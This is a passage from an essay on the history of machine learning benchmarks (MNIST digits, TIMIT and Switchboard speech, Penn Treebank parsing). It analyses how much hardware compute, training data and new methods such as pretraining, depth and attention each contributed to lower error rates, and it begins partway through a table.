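| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 0.41% (0.39%) | 66.7 | 111 | 6.1 |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 0.35% (0.32%) | 114.5 | 191 | 10.5 |
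| Nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 | 0.44% (0.43%) | 107.7 | 180 | 9.8 |

The best network got 35 digits wrong, and for 30 of those its second guess was right. Its 114.5 hours of training on the GPU would have taken 4,580 hours, or about 190 days, on the 2008 processor and about ten years on the slower one. These estimates are slightly too high in one respect, because they assume a 40-fold speedup throughout. The GPU sped up the distortion of images only tenfold, but that step took just 5% to 15% of the time.

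The factor of 20 is more uncertain, but LeNet-5 provides a check. It had about 340,000 connections, and in 1998 its makers trained it with 20 passes through 60,000 images. That comes to about 4 × 10¹¹ weight updates if each connection counts once per image. Cireşan and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ for each of their networks, at least 2,400 times as many. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on a 200 MHz processor, so one of their networks would have taken at least 13 to 20 years. On the Sparc 10 of 1995, where LeNet-5 took 20 days, it would have taken more than 130 years. "Ten years" is therefore a reasonable lower estimate for the late 1990s but far too low for the start of the decade.

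Good but not record-breaking results took much less computation. Even the largest networks got below 1% error in under two GPU hours, or at most 67 days on the slower processor. A patient laboratory could have done that in 1998, but it had little reason to, because convolution let LeNet-5 reach 0.8% with far less computation, in two to three days.

The experiment also bears on the old belief that plain backpropagation can't train deep networks. The activation function, which LeNet-5 had used too, was $1.7159\tanh(0.6666a)$. Its slope in the middle is about 1.14, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid. The starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, with a variance of about 0.00083. In a layer of $n$ units the contributions partly cancel, so near the middle of the curve each layer multiplies the gradient by roughly

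$$c \approx 1.14\sqrt{0.00083\,n}$$

Each layer multiplies the gradient by a factor $c$, which is 1.04 for layers of 1,000 units, so the gradient hardly changes from layer to layer at the start of training. With layers of 100 units and the same starting weights, $c$ would be 0.33, and eight layers would shrink the gradient about 7,000-fold. The wide layers needed more computation, but they also kept the gradient from vanishing. Larger starting weights could have done the same for a narrower network, but only if its designers knew to use them.

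### Committees of networks

The next records came from averaging the outputs of several networks, which took still more compute. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) combined seven networks that shared the best plain design. They trained one on the original digits and the others on digits squeezed or stretched to six different widths, so that the networks would make different mistakes. The individual error rates ranged from 0.35% to 0.52%, and the committee's was 0.31%. A committee of seven convolutional networks reached 0.27% later that year.

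Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, then averaged 35 convolutional networks and reached an error rate of 0.23%, close to the human estimate. Each network took almost 14 hours to train, or about 20 days for all 35 on a single GPU. On the original digits, the individual networks averaged 0.47%. Based on the description of their layers, each had roughly 76,000 weights, not many more than LeNet-5, which had an error rate of 0.8%. They also used a newer way of summarizing neighboring units, trained with elastic distortion, and made about 800 passes through the data instead of 20.

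The 2012 paper reports that computers became more than 60,000 times faster, far more than the earlier factor of 20, because it compares a 33 MHz home-computer chip from 1991 with a high-end chip from 2011. The factor of 20 is for single processor cores and starts in the late 1990s. Any statement about "1990s computers" can be off by a factor of ten or more unless it names the year and the machine.

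### How much of the gain was compute?

Cireşan and colleagues concluded in 2010 that progress in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms and software. Their results support this only in part, because although they held the learning procedure fixed, they relied on elastic distortion, an idea from 2003. In their 2011 paper, seven plain networks with 800 hidden units averaged 1.80% errors without distortion and 0.69% with it, a drop of about 1.1 percentage points. Moving to the network with 12 million weights lowered the error to 0.35%, a further drop of about a third of a point.

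The two gains also depend on each other, though not equally. Cireşan and colleagues call distortion essential for networks of that size, which would otherwise memorize the training images. More compute without the distorted images would probably have been wasted. Distortion depended less on compute, since it helped small networks a lot and took little processing time. A processor 20 times slower than the 2008 one would have needed about half an hour to distort the whole training set. Researchers had enough computing power to use elastic distortion in 1998, but nobody had tried it on MNIST.

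The success of distortion is reasonable evidence that data was the constraint. Distortion makes more training images, and it would hardly have helped so much if 60,000 images were enough. Real digits might have worked as well, and NIST had several hundred thousand more. Data was still scarce in 1998 in the sense that more of it would have improved results.

But later methods did well without any extra images. With pretraining, a convolutional network reached an error rate of 0.60% on the original images in 2006, and a 2009 variant reached 0.53%. Yadav and Bottou trained two newer convolutional designs, VGG-11 (2014) and ResNet-18 (2016), without distortion or other preprocessing, and got 0.37% and 0.41%. LeNet-5 got 0.95% under the same restriction. Later ideas and computers therefore cut the error by more than half with the same 60,000 images from 1994.

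A bigger weakness of MNIST as a counterexample is that there was little left to gain. Between 1995 and 2012 the record improved by 0.47 percentage points, or 47 digits out of 10,000. The methods in the 1995 comparison already spanned 7.7 points, from the linear classifier to the combined LeNets. The GPU run of 2010 got only five more digits right than the best network of 2003. The number of errors has fallen by two thirds since 1995, but many of the last mistakes involve broken strokes or wrong labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that people can read essentially all MNIST digits, unlike the older postal ones, and that researchers now widely consider the set too easy. By the definition of lag to best use, MNIST had a lag of about 16 years, ending with the result of 2010, although programs could already read digits when that period began.

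### Testing the record on the lost digits

A record set by a margin of a few digits may also not reflect a better method. Hundreds of papers have reported scores on the same 10,000 test images, and some methods may have won by luck or by fitting the quirks of those images. One way to check is to test the methods on the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers never released.

Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the MNIST digits from NIST's originals, following two surviving paragraphs of instructions and old image-resizing code. They compared their digits with the real ones and corrected their program until nearly all matched. Their first training set had one extra image of a zero, a duplicate that MNIST's makers had found and removed. They named the rebuilt dataset QMNIST and trained old and new methods on the official MNIST training images.

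| Method | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three modern networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method does worse on the lost digits. For LeNet-5 the difference is 0.26 points, more than the improvement in the record from 2003 to 2012. Yadav and Bottou attribute such gaps to repeated use of the official test set. The lost digits may also be a bit harder, because nearest neighbors has almost nothing to tune and still does 0.24 points worse on them. The order of the methods barely changes, though ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places.

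The order is more reliable than the error rates because all methods face the same images. The usual 95% margin for an error of 0.35% on 10,000 images is about 0.12 points either way, which would make 0.35% and 0.40% indistinguishable. A paired test looks only at images on which two programs differ. If $n_{12}$ is the number that only the first gets wrong and $n_{21}$ the number that only the second gets wrong, the first is worse, with 95% confidence, when

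$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

The 2003 record had 40 errors and the 2010 record had 35, a difference of 5. The condition holds only if the two programs differ on at most eight images, so they must share at least 34 errors. That seems unlikely for such different networks, although Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better. The step from 0.40% to 0.39% can't pass the test. The larger falls, from 70 errors to 35 and from 40 to 23, would be significant even if the programs had no errors in common.

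The error rates of LeNet-5 and VGG-11, both trained without distorted images, differ by 0.45 percentage points on the official test digits and 0.55 percentage points on the lost ones.

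## Recorded speech: TIMIT and Switchboard

TIMIT left later methods much more room for improvement than MNIST did. Early programs already read about 99% of MNIST's test digits correctly, but for most of the 1990s the best recognizers got about 25% of TIMIT's speech sounds wrong, counting substitutions, omissions and insertions. This measure, called the *phone error rate*, had fallen to 8.3% by 2020.

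TIMIT has five hours of speech, but researchers usually leave out two of each speaker's ten sentences because every speaker read the same two, which could bias the results. The standard training set without them has 3,696 sentences by 462 speakers, or roughly three hours of speech. The core test set has 192 sentences by 24 speakers. These contain roughly 7,000 phones, so an error rate of 23% has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

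### How the older recognizers worked

For decades, most recognizers combined a *hidden Markov model*, which describes the order of sounds, with *Gaussian mixtures*, which describe what each sound is like. They first cut a recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and turned each window into a *frame* of 39 numbers. Thirteen of these described the loudness and how the energy was spread over low and high frequencies, and the other 26 described how those thirteen were changing.

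The hidden Markov model splits each phone into three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. TIMIT uses 61 phone labels, which makes 183 states. They are "hidden" because the program sees only the frames and must infer the states. Each state $s$ has a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, which gives the likelihood of a frame $x$:

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_m c_m \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \sigma_m^2)$$

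Here $c_m$ is the weight of bell curve $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are its center and width. The model also has a probability for each move from one state to another. To recognize a recording, the program looks for the path through the states that has the highest product of likelihoods and move probabilities.

For example, three frames from the word "she", with one state per sound, might fit "sh" with likelihoods 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and "ee" with likelihoods 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The probability of staying in a sound is 0.8, and the probability of moving to the next is 0.2. Two frames of "sh" and one of "ee" score 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.034. One frame of "sh" and two of "ee" score 0.027, and three frames of "sh" score 0.019, so the program chooses the first path.

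A neural network can replace the Gaussian mixtures without changing the rest of the system, including the search for the best path. It typically takes 11 neighboring frames, or 429 numbers, as input and outputs a probability for each of the 183 states.

### Error rates on TIMIT

Researchers tried neural networks on TIMIT almost immediately. *Phoneme Recognition from the TIMIT Database Using Recurrent Error Propagation Networks* (Robinson and Fallside, 1990) described a recurrent network, which feeds some of its output back in as it moves through a recording. The report dates from March 1990, seven months before the full version of TIMIT came out.

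Most of the error rates below come from *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a review by four research groups. Each year is that of the paper that reported the result, so the conventional hidden Markov model has a late date although the method is old.

| Method | Year | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional hidden Markov model | 2009 | 27.3% |
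| Recurrent neural network | 1994 | 26.1% |
| Hidden Markov model with Bayesian training | 1998 | 25.6% |
| Hidden trajectory model, which follows movements of the vocal tract | 2007 | 24.8% |
| Several classifiers with different inputs | 1998 | 24.4% |
| First deep belief network | 2009 | 23.0% |
| Deep belief network with less processed input | 2011 | 20.7% |

The 24.4% result stood for eleven years, until Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton beat it with a network described in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), 19 years after TIMIT's full release. A year later, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, by Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, reached 20.5% with a more elaborate first layer.

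The 2009 result, an error rate of 23.0%, was better than it looks because it excludes the silences at the start and end of each recording. Dahl and colleagues scored their best network both ways and got 21.7% without the silences and 20.5% with them. A similar correction would lower the 2009 error rate to about 22%.

The older method was improving too. At about the same time, researchers at IBM applied techniques from large commercial-style recognizers to TIMIT, still with Gaussian mixtures. Dahl and colleagues give IBM's error rate as 22.7%. The 2012 review lists 21.7% for a system of this kind, which is better than the 22.4% it gives for a deep belief network with the same kind of input. So the first deep networks were not clearly better than what experts could get from hidden Markov models, and some of the progress around 2009 did not involve neural networks.

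### Pretraining one layer at a time

The 2009 network was new mostly in how it was trained. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had published the training method in 2006 and tried it on MNIST. The method starts by building the network from the bottom layer up, without using labels.

The first hidden layer learns to reconstruct windows of speech. The program feeds in a window $v$ and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weights. It then runs the same weights backwards to produce a reconstruction of the window, and computes the hidden units again from that. Each weight changes by

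$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\right)$$

where $\langle v_i h_j\rangle$ is the average product of input $i$ and hidden unit $j$. With inputs that are only on or off, this is simply how often the two are on together. If that happens in 60% of real windows and 40% of reconstructions, a step size of 0.01 raises the weight by 0.002. The changes stop when the reconstructions resemble the data.

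The program then freezes the first layer and uses its outputs as the data for a second layer, and so on. Finally, it adds an output layer for the 183 states and trains the whole network on the labels with backpropagation. The hidden layers already respond to common patterns in speech, so backpropagation only has to adjust them.

The case for pretraining is that labels contain little information. A choice among 183 states carries at most 7.5 bits, while a window of 429 numbers carries far more. *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, argues that learning the structure of the windows lets a network have many more weights before it starts to memorize its training examples, and so get more out of the same three hours of speech.

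### Which changes mattered

In 2009, Mohamed and colleagues trained networks with one to eight hidden layers of 2,048 units. Adding a second layer cut the error a lot, and from four layers on, the test error stayed between 23% and 24%. Width hardly mattered. Four-layer networks with 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072 units per layer all had an error of about 23.4%. The record network had four layers of 2,048 units and a fifth of 128, with about 13.7 million weights in total.

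Later experiments changed one thing at a time. The results below are all on the TIMIT core test set and come from the 2012 review and *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling* (Mohamed, Hinton and Penn, 2012).

| Change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers of 512 units instead of one layer of 2,048 | 24.5% | 23.6% |
| Pretraining a six-layer network instead of starting from random weights | 23.4% | 22.4% |
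| Less processed input for the best pretrained networks | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| Less processed input for a network with one hidden layer and no pretraining | 24.3% | 23.5% |

The six-layer network without pretraining beat the 1998 record by a point. Pretraining improved the result by another point, which is about the margin of error for a test set this small. Hinton and colleagues report, however, that it helped every network with more than one hidden layer. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) concluded that with plenty of labeled data, pretraining mainly gives the starting weights the right size. Simpler methods can do that too, as the wide layers did in the plain networks for MNIST.

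The biggest single gain came from changing the networks' input. The usual 39 numbers per frame are the result of a transformation that makes them nearly independent of each other, which suits Gaussian mixtures but discards much of the sound. Networks don't need independent inputs, and giving them the energy in 40 frequency bands, without that last transformation, lowered the error of the best ones by 1.7 points. This required no new recordings and little extra computation. In their manuscript on acoustic modeling, Mohamed and colleagues write that the transformation, the mixtures and the hidden Markov model developed together when computers were too slow for the alternatives. If so, slow computers shaped ideas about speech that people still held after computers became faster.

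GPUs mattered partly because they let researchers experiment. On one GPU, a pass through the training set with the largest 2009 network took about 5 minutes in pretraining and 13 minutes in backpropagation. Dahl and colleagues needed nearly 60 hours for a full run, including 34 hours for their special first layer. Hinton and colleagues estimate that GPUs made training 10 to 100 times faster. By that estimate, Dahl's run would have taken 25 to 250 days on an ordinary processor.

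Even with GPUs, researchers could run only a limited number of experiments. The Toronto group considered eight depths, four widths and six lengths of input window, or 192 combinations. At about a day each, training them all on one GPU would have taken more than six months. Deng and colleagues recall that training was too slow to establish which parts of the method made it work, and that many of the original choices were guesses. TIMIT's small size was an advantage because it allowed more trial and error. Researchers at Microsoft and Google started from network designs that had worked on TIMIT, because their own datasets were too large for that many experiments.

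### Large networks in the 1990s

Hinton and colleagues attribute the long wait to hardware and learning algorithms that, around 1990, were inadequate for training networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of data. Networks with one hidden layer were practical, but they did not outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough for people to switch. Most laboratories used these networks only to supply extra inputs to the older systems.

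A few groups trained very large networks with a single hidden layer. In *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) tested every combination of four network sizes and four amounts of training speech, up to 4,000 hidden units and 74 hours. Errors fell most when both grew together, so researchers knew a decade before deep networks took over that data and compute were complements here. The group then doubled the network to 8,000 units, about 2.5 million weights, and trained it on 142 hours of speech. Combined with a recurrent network, it had a word error rate of 25.4%, compared with 27.2% for the best 4,000-unit network in the same combination.

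That training run took 21 days on special-purpose hardware and made about 10¹⁵ weight updates, as many as the GPU-trained digit networks of 2010 needed. Training on this scale was therefore more feasible in the late 1990s than one would expect from ordinary processors, at least for a laboratory that could build its own hardware.

TIMIT's training set has about 1.1 million frames, so one pass takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ updates for the record network of 2009. The special hardware would have finished a pass in less than eight hours, and a hundred passes in a month, if it could run such a network at the same speed. The network in the last row of the table above, with one hidden layer and less processed input, had about 1.6 million weights and would have needed less than an hour per pass. Its error rate of 23.5% would have been a record in 1999, and reaching it required a different choice of input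 but no pretraining or depth.

This estimate relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1999 knew which settings to use. The evidence available then favored much smaller networks. Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, found that if training time is limited, the best network has about one weight for every 25 training frames. For TIMIT, that would mean about 44,000 weights, and the 2009 network had about 300 times as many. The rule was sensible for getting the most from a few weeks of computation on a large collection of news broadcasts, but anyone who applied it to TIMIT would not have tried a network as large as the one that worked.

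I would read the 1990s as a period in which compute was binding for most laboratories and ideas were binding for the best-equipped ones.

 

### Switchboard: a better method or seven times the data

Switchboard, released in 1992, contains about 2,400 telephone conversations between strangers, which are harder to recognize than TIMIT's read sentences. Researchers score speech recognizers on it by *word error rate*, which counts wrong, missing and extra words.

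In 2011 a Microsoft group replaced the Gaussian mixtures in a strong recognizer with a neural network that had seven hidden layers. The group trained both versions on the same 309 hours of speech. Hinton and colleagues list the steps between the two versions.

| System | Hours of speech | Weights or other adjustable numbers (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 29.4 | 27.4% |
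| Network with one hidden layer, one frame as input | 309 | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| The same with ten neighboring frames added | 309 | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 309 | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| The same with more accurate labels for the frames | 309 | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| The same with two thirds of the weights removed | 309 | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures with adaptation to each speaker | 2,000 | 102.4 | 18.6% |

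Going from one hidden layer to seven cut the error by 6.1 points without adding any weights. A network uses each weight once per frame, so the two networks also needed about the same computation for each pass. Depth therefore counts as an idea in the sense used here. GPUs made it practical to train either network on 309 hours of speech. Pretraining contributed less than one point.

The last two rows show how far a method can substitute for data. The deep network matched an older system trained on more than six times as much speech. The older system also adapted to each speaker and combined the results of several passes over each recording, so the extra data alone would probably not have been enough to match the deep network.

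Mohamed and colleagues explain in their 2012 paper why a network can learn more from each hour of speech than a Gaussian mixture can. Suppose the low frequencies of a sound can show any of 10 patterns and the high frequencies any of 10 others. A Gaussian mixture needs a separate bell curve for each of the 100 combinations, so each curve learns from about 1% of the frames. A network can use 10 units for the low patterns and 10 for the high ones, and each pattern appears in about 10% of the frames.

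The relative benefit of better methods and more data varied a lot from task to task. On English news broadcasts, with 50 hours of speech, a deep network lowered the word error rate from 18.8% to 17.5%. Giving the older method 430 hours lowered it to 16.0%, so the extra data helped more. For voice searches on Microsoft's Bing, a network trained on 24 hours got 69.6% of sentences entirely right, 5.8 points more than the older method's 63.8%. Doubling the labeled speech raised the network's score by another 2.1 points, to 71.7%, though a tenfold increase might have helped more than the new method did.

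More data remained useful as methods improved. Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012) trained a deep network on the 2,000 hours of Fisher, a newer collection of telephone calls. The network had a word error rate of 14.4%, against 19.6% for Gaussian mixtures, but training took 59 days on a GPU. If a GPU is 10 to 100 times faster than an ordinary processor, the range Hinton and colleagues give, the same training would have taken between 1.6 and 16 years on an ordinary processor. At that scale, compute was clearly the limit on using data that researchers already had.

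Some of the training data used in 2012 also depended on twenty years of work on hidden Markov models. To train a network, researchers needed a label for every frame, and they got these by using a hidden Markov model to align each recording with its transcript. Google used its existing recognizer to label 5,870 hours of voice input this way. In the Bing experiments, a more accurate older system produced better labels, which led to a better network.

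Progress continued with much the same recordings. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports a word error rate of 5.8% on a standard set of Switchboard calls, just below the 5.9% of professional transcribers. Gaussian mixtures trained on 2,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 17.1% on the same calls. The 2016 system, from Microsoft, combined several convolutional and recurrent networks, types that dated back to the 1980s and 1990s. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) similarly describes the deep networks of its time as closely related to long-standing ones, but with more computing power, larger training sets and better optimization.

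### Unlabeled speech and wav2vec 2.0

Deep recurrent networks reduced the phone error rate on TIMIT to 17.7% in 2013. By 2018, the best networks trained only on TIMIT had reached around 14%, about two fifths lower than the 1998 record, with the same three hours of speech.

The next large drop in the phone error rate on TIMIT came from training on other recordings as well. In 2020 Facebook researchers, including Mohamed from the 2009 paper, presented wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabeled speech before it is trained on any transcripts. Convolutional layers turn the raw sound into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. The program hides about half of these lists, and a transformer has to pick the right one for each gap from 101 candidates, 100 of them taken from elsewhere in the same recording. To do this well, the network has to learn which sounds tend to occur together. After training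 on 960 hours of audiobooks without their text, and then on TIMIT's labeled sentences, it reached a phone error rate of 8.3%.

Between 2019 and 2020, the error on TIMIT fell by more than six points because of a better training task and a larger network, with hardly any change in the data. TIMIT's three hours of speech were probably too little by then, but more speech was already available. LibriVox volunteers had been recording audiobooks since 2005, and researchers had released 960 hours of them as a dataset in 2015. The first version of wav2vec, in 2019, trained on about the same amount of unlabeled speech and had an error rate of 14.7% on TIMIT, no better than networks trained without audiobooks.

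Researchers also wanted to use unlabeled speech long before they succeeded. Dahl and colleagues proposed it in 2010 as a next step for pretraining. An early trial on the Bing data was discouraging: doubling the unlabeled speech from 24 to 48 hours raised the share of correct sentences only from 69.6% to 69.8%. That trial was too small to settle the matter, since wav2vec 2.0 used about 300 times as much speech as TIMIT's training set. A trial on the later scale would have required a very large amount of computing by 2010 standards. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 trained for 2.3 days on 128 GPUs, or about 7,000 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for Dahl and colleagues, and each of the newer GPUs was many times faster.

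Once the method worked, more unlabeled speech did help. With ten minutes of transcribed audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of about 7% on clear recordings after pretraining on 960 hours of unlabeled speech, and 4.8% after 53,000 hours. Transcripts, which had been the laborious part of making TIMIT, became much less important. In 2021 a successor called wav2vec-U learned only from unlabeled recordings and unrelated written text. It got 11.3% of TIMIT's phones wrong, about half the error rate of the 2009 network that had used all the labels.

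## Parsed sentences: the Penn Treebank

Statistical methods got good results from the Penn Treebank within about three years of its first phase. Neural networks took between 11 and 26 years, depending on how much grammar their designers built in and whether success means matching the older methods or clearly beating them.

In its first phase, from 1989 to 1992, the project gave over half of its tagged words a skeletal parse, which marks the main phrases and leaves out finer distinctions. A program called Fidditch proposed a parse for each sentence. Where it couldn't tell how a phrase fitted in, it left the phrase loose, and annotators joined the pieces. Marcus and colleagues illustrate this with a long sentence about Japanese managers in Mexico, whose core is "managers always buck up nervous newcomers". For these words Fidditch produced two pieces, with question marks on the parts it couldn't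 place:

`(S (NP managers) (? always) (VP buck))`
`(? (PP up (NP nervous newcomers)))`

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase. Fidditch had treated "up nervous newcomers" like "up the stairs". The annotators' version is:

`(S (NP managers) always (VP buck up (NP nervous newcomers)))`

Proofreaders later went through over a million words at about 4,000 words an hour. At that speed they caught gross errors but had no time to check where every prepositional phrase belonged, so some of the parses treated as correct are probably wrong.

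Most parsing research uses only the *Wall Street Journal* part. The standard training set has 39,832 sentences (about 910,000 words) and the test set has 2,416. A phrase in a parser's output counts as correct if it covers the same words as a phrase in the treebank and has the same label. Precision $P$ is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser found. The F1 score combines them:

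$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a parser attached Fidditch's mistaken prepositional phrase to the verb, its tree would have five phrases, including all four correct ones. Recall would be 100%, precision 80% and the F1 score 88.9.

### Statistical parsers

A statistical parser gives every possible tree for a sentence a probability and picks the most probable one. In the simplest version, a tree is a set of rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and the parser counts how often each rule occurs in the training trees. The probability of a tree $T$ with sentence $S$ is the product over its rules:

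$$P(T,S) = \prod_i P(\text{right side}_i \mid \text{left side}_i)$$

A parser of this kind that uses only part-of-speech tags scores about 72. It can't determine that "with a fork" describes the eating in "ate pasta with a fork", while "with cheese" describes the pasta in "ate pasta with cheese".

The parsers of the 1990s labeled each phrase with its most important word, called its head. *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing* (Collins, 1997) uses the example "Last week Marks bought Brooks". The top rule becomes "a sentence headed by *bought* consists of a noun phrase headed by *week*, a noun phrase headed by *Marks* and a verb phrase headed by *bought*". Few such rules occur twice in 40,000 sentences, so Collins's parser breaks each rule into steps, choosing the central phrase first and then each neighbor separately, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. It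 also blends estimates based on exact words with more general ones. If the estimate based on the exact word is 0.4, the estimate based on its part of speech is 0.1 and the first gets a weight of 0.3, the blended estimate is 0.19.

| Parser | Year | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Magerman | 1995 | 84.1 |
| Collins | 1996 | 85.5 |
| Charniak | 1997 | 86.6 |
| Collins | 1997 | 87.8 |
| Collins | 1999 | 88.2 |
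| Charniak | 2000 | 89.5 |
| Henderson (neural network) | 2003 | 89.1 |
| Henderson (neural network) | 2004 | 90.1 |
| Berkeley Parser | 2006 | 90.4 |

More data would have helped these parsers, since much of their ingenuity went into coping with rare words and rare rules, but better methods seem to have helped more. Charniak's 1997 parser analyzed 30 million words of raw text and learned from its own output. Together with a way of grouping similar words, this raised its score on sentences of up to 40 words from 86.6 to 87.5. His next parser used neither technique and reached 90.1. In *A Maximum-Entropy-Inspired Parser*, Charniak (2000) found that one small change, guessing the part of speech of a phrase's head before guessing the head itself, raised the score by nearly two points on its own, about twice the gain from the 30 million words and the word groups combined.

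### Neural parsers with grammar built in

Neural networks could already parse accurately before the 2010s. *Inducing History Representations for Broad Coverage Statistical Parsing* (Henderson, 2003) describes a network with 80 hidden units that came within 0.6 points of the best parsers of the time. It builds a tree through a series of small decisions, such as reading the next word, starting a new phrase above the current one or attaching a finished phrase to its parent. The network learned its own summary of all the decisions so far, whereas earlier parsers based each decision on features of the partial tree that their designers had picked by hand.

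Henderson built in one piece of knowledge, that nearby parts of the tree matter most. At each step the network receives its earlier summaries for the neighboring phrases. When he replaced these summaries with the phrases' plain labels, the F1 score on validation sentences fell from 88.8 to 80.5.

The only earlier neural parser tested on the same data, by Costa and colleagues in 2001, had 57.8% recall and 64.9% precision, for an F1 score of about 61. Its only input was part-of-speech tags. One version of Henderson's network, also limited to those tags, scored about 84 two years later. A better design produced this gain of more than 20 points without any new sentences.

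Compute was also a limit. Henderson's best network of 2003 took 10 days to train on a 502 MHz computer and about two minutes to parse a sentence. It treated all but about 4,200 combinations of word and tag as unknown. A larger vocabulary would probably have helped, but Henderson (2004) reports in *Discriminative Training of a Neural Network Statistical Parser* that training with about 12,000 combinations was so slow that no run had finished. His 2004 parser reached 90.1 with the small vocabulary by learning to distinguish the correct tree from the most plausible wrong ones. Only one published parser did better, by 0.6 points.

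### Attention or more sentences

The longer wait was for a general-purpose network that starts with no knowledge of trees. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2015), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, treated parsing as translation, from English into a string of brackets. For "John has a dog." the network has to write:

`(S (NP XX )NP (VP XX (NP XX XX )NP )VP . )S`

Each XX stands for a word. The model uses two *long short-term memory* (LSTM) networks, a type of recurrent network from 1997 with gates that control what it keeps in memory. One LSTM reads the sentence and the other writes the tree. In the plain version, the second gets only the first one's final state, a fixed-size list of numbers that has to represent the whole sentence.

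*Attention* lets the second LSTM look back at the sentence for every symbol it writes. The first LSTM stores a list of numbers $h_i$ for each word $i$. When the second is in state $d_t$, about to write symbol $t$, it gives each word a score:

$$u_i = v^{\top}\tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 d_t)$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights that backpropagation adjusts along with the rest of the network. The scores then become shares that add up to 1, and the shares give a weighted average of the stored lists:

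$$a_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad d'_t = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

If the words in "dogs bark loudly" get scores of 1, 3 and 0, their shares are 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04, so the average consists mostly of the numbers stored for "bark". The network combines this average with its state to pick the next symbol.

| Network | Training sentences | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 40,000 hand-parsed | Below 70 |
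| LSTM with attention | 40,000 hand-parsed | 88.3 |
| Five LSTMs with attention, combined | 40,000 hand-parsed | 90.5 |
| LSTM without attention | About 7 million, nearly all machine-parsed | 90.5 |
| LSTM with attention | About 11 million, nearly all machine-parsed | 92.1 |

The Berkeley Parser, trained on the same 40,000 sentences, scored 90.4. Researchers could bring a network that performed badly on the treebank up to that level either by adding attention and combining five networks, with no new sentences, or by training it without attention on about 175 times as many sentences.

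This is probably the cleanest comparison of an idea with extra data on any of the datasets so far, though it has complications. Both small-data networks used dropout, which raised the score of the one with attention by about two points. Vinyals and colleagues also started their networks with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, learned from a separate corpus of 10 billion words. The 88.3 therefore isn't strictly a result from the treebank alone, but starting from random vectors lowered the score on development sentences by only 0.3 points, from 88.7 to 88.4.

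An earlier draft, from February 2015, shows that ideas other than attention could also help. Instead of attention, Vinyals and colleagues used a hand-written procedure that told the network which word it had reached. Trained on 90,000 hand-parsed sentences from several treebanks, single networks of this kind scored around 78, and ten combined scored 87.1. The attention network later learned by itself to step from word to word in much the same way. It also had access to the context stored with each word, while the procedure supplied only the word.

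The machine-parsed sentences also relied on earlier work. The 7 million sentences had been labeled by the Berkeley Parser, which was itself trained on hand-parsed treebanks, and the network without attention matched that parser's score. The researchers chose the 11 million sentences more selectively, keeping only those for which two different parsers produced the same tree. The network with attention scored 92.1 after they removed any sentences that also appeared in the test set, which lowered the score by about half a point. McClosky and colleagues had reached the same score in 2006 by training an older parser partly on its own output.

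More than doubling the hand-parsed training data did not improve the Berkeley Parser on newspaper text. According to the February draft, the parser scored 90.4 on the *Wall Street Journal* test whether it trained on the standard 40,000 sentences or on all 90,000. The added sentences came from other sources, and they helped a lot on text from those sources.

Attention and machine-parsed data were largely substitutes. Attention added more than 18 points with 40,000 sentences, but only about one with millions of selected sentences. In the larger setting, the draft's network scored 92.3 on development sentences without attention, and Vinyals and colleagues reported 93.3 with attention in a later preprint, both before the overlapping sentences were removed. This second comparison is rougher because the networks also differed in size and in the number of sentences. Attention came from machine translation,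 where training sets were far larger, so researchers may have found the idea with one dataset and then used it on another.

### Predicting the next word

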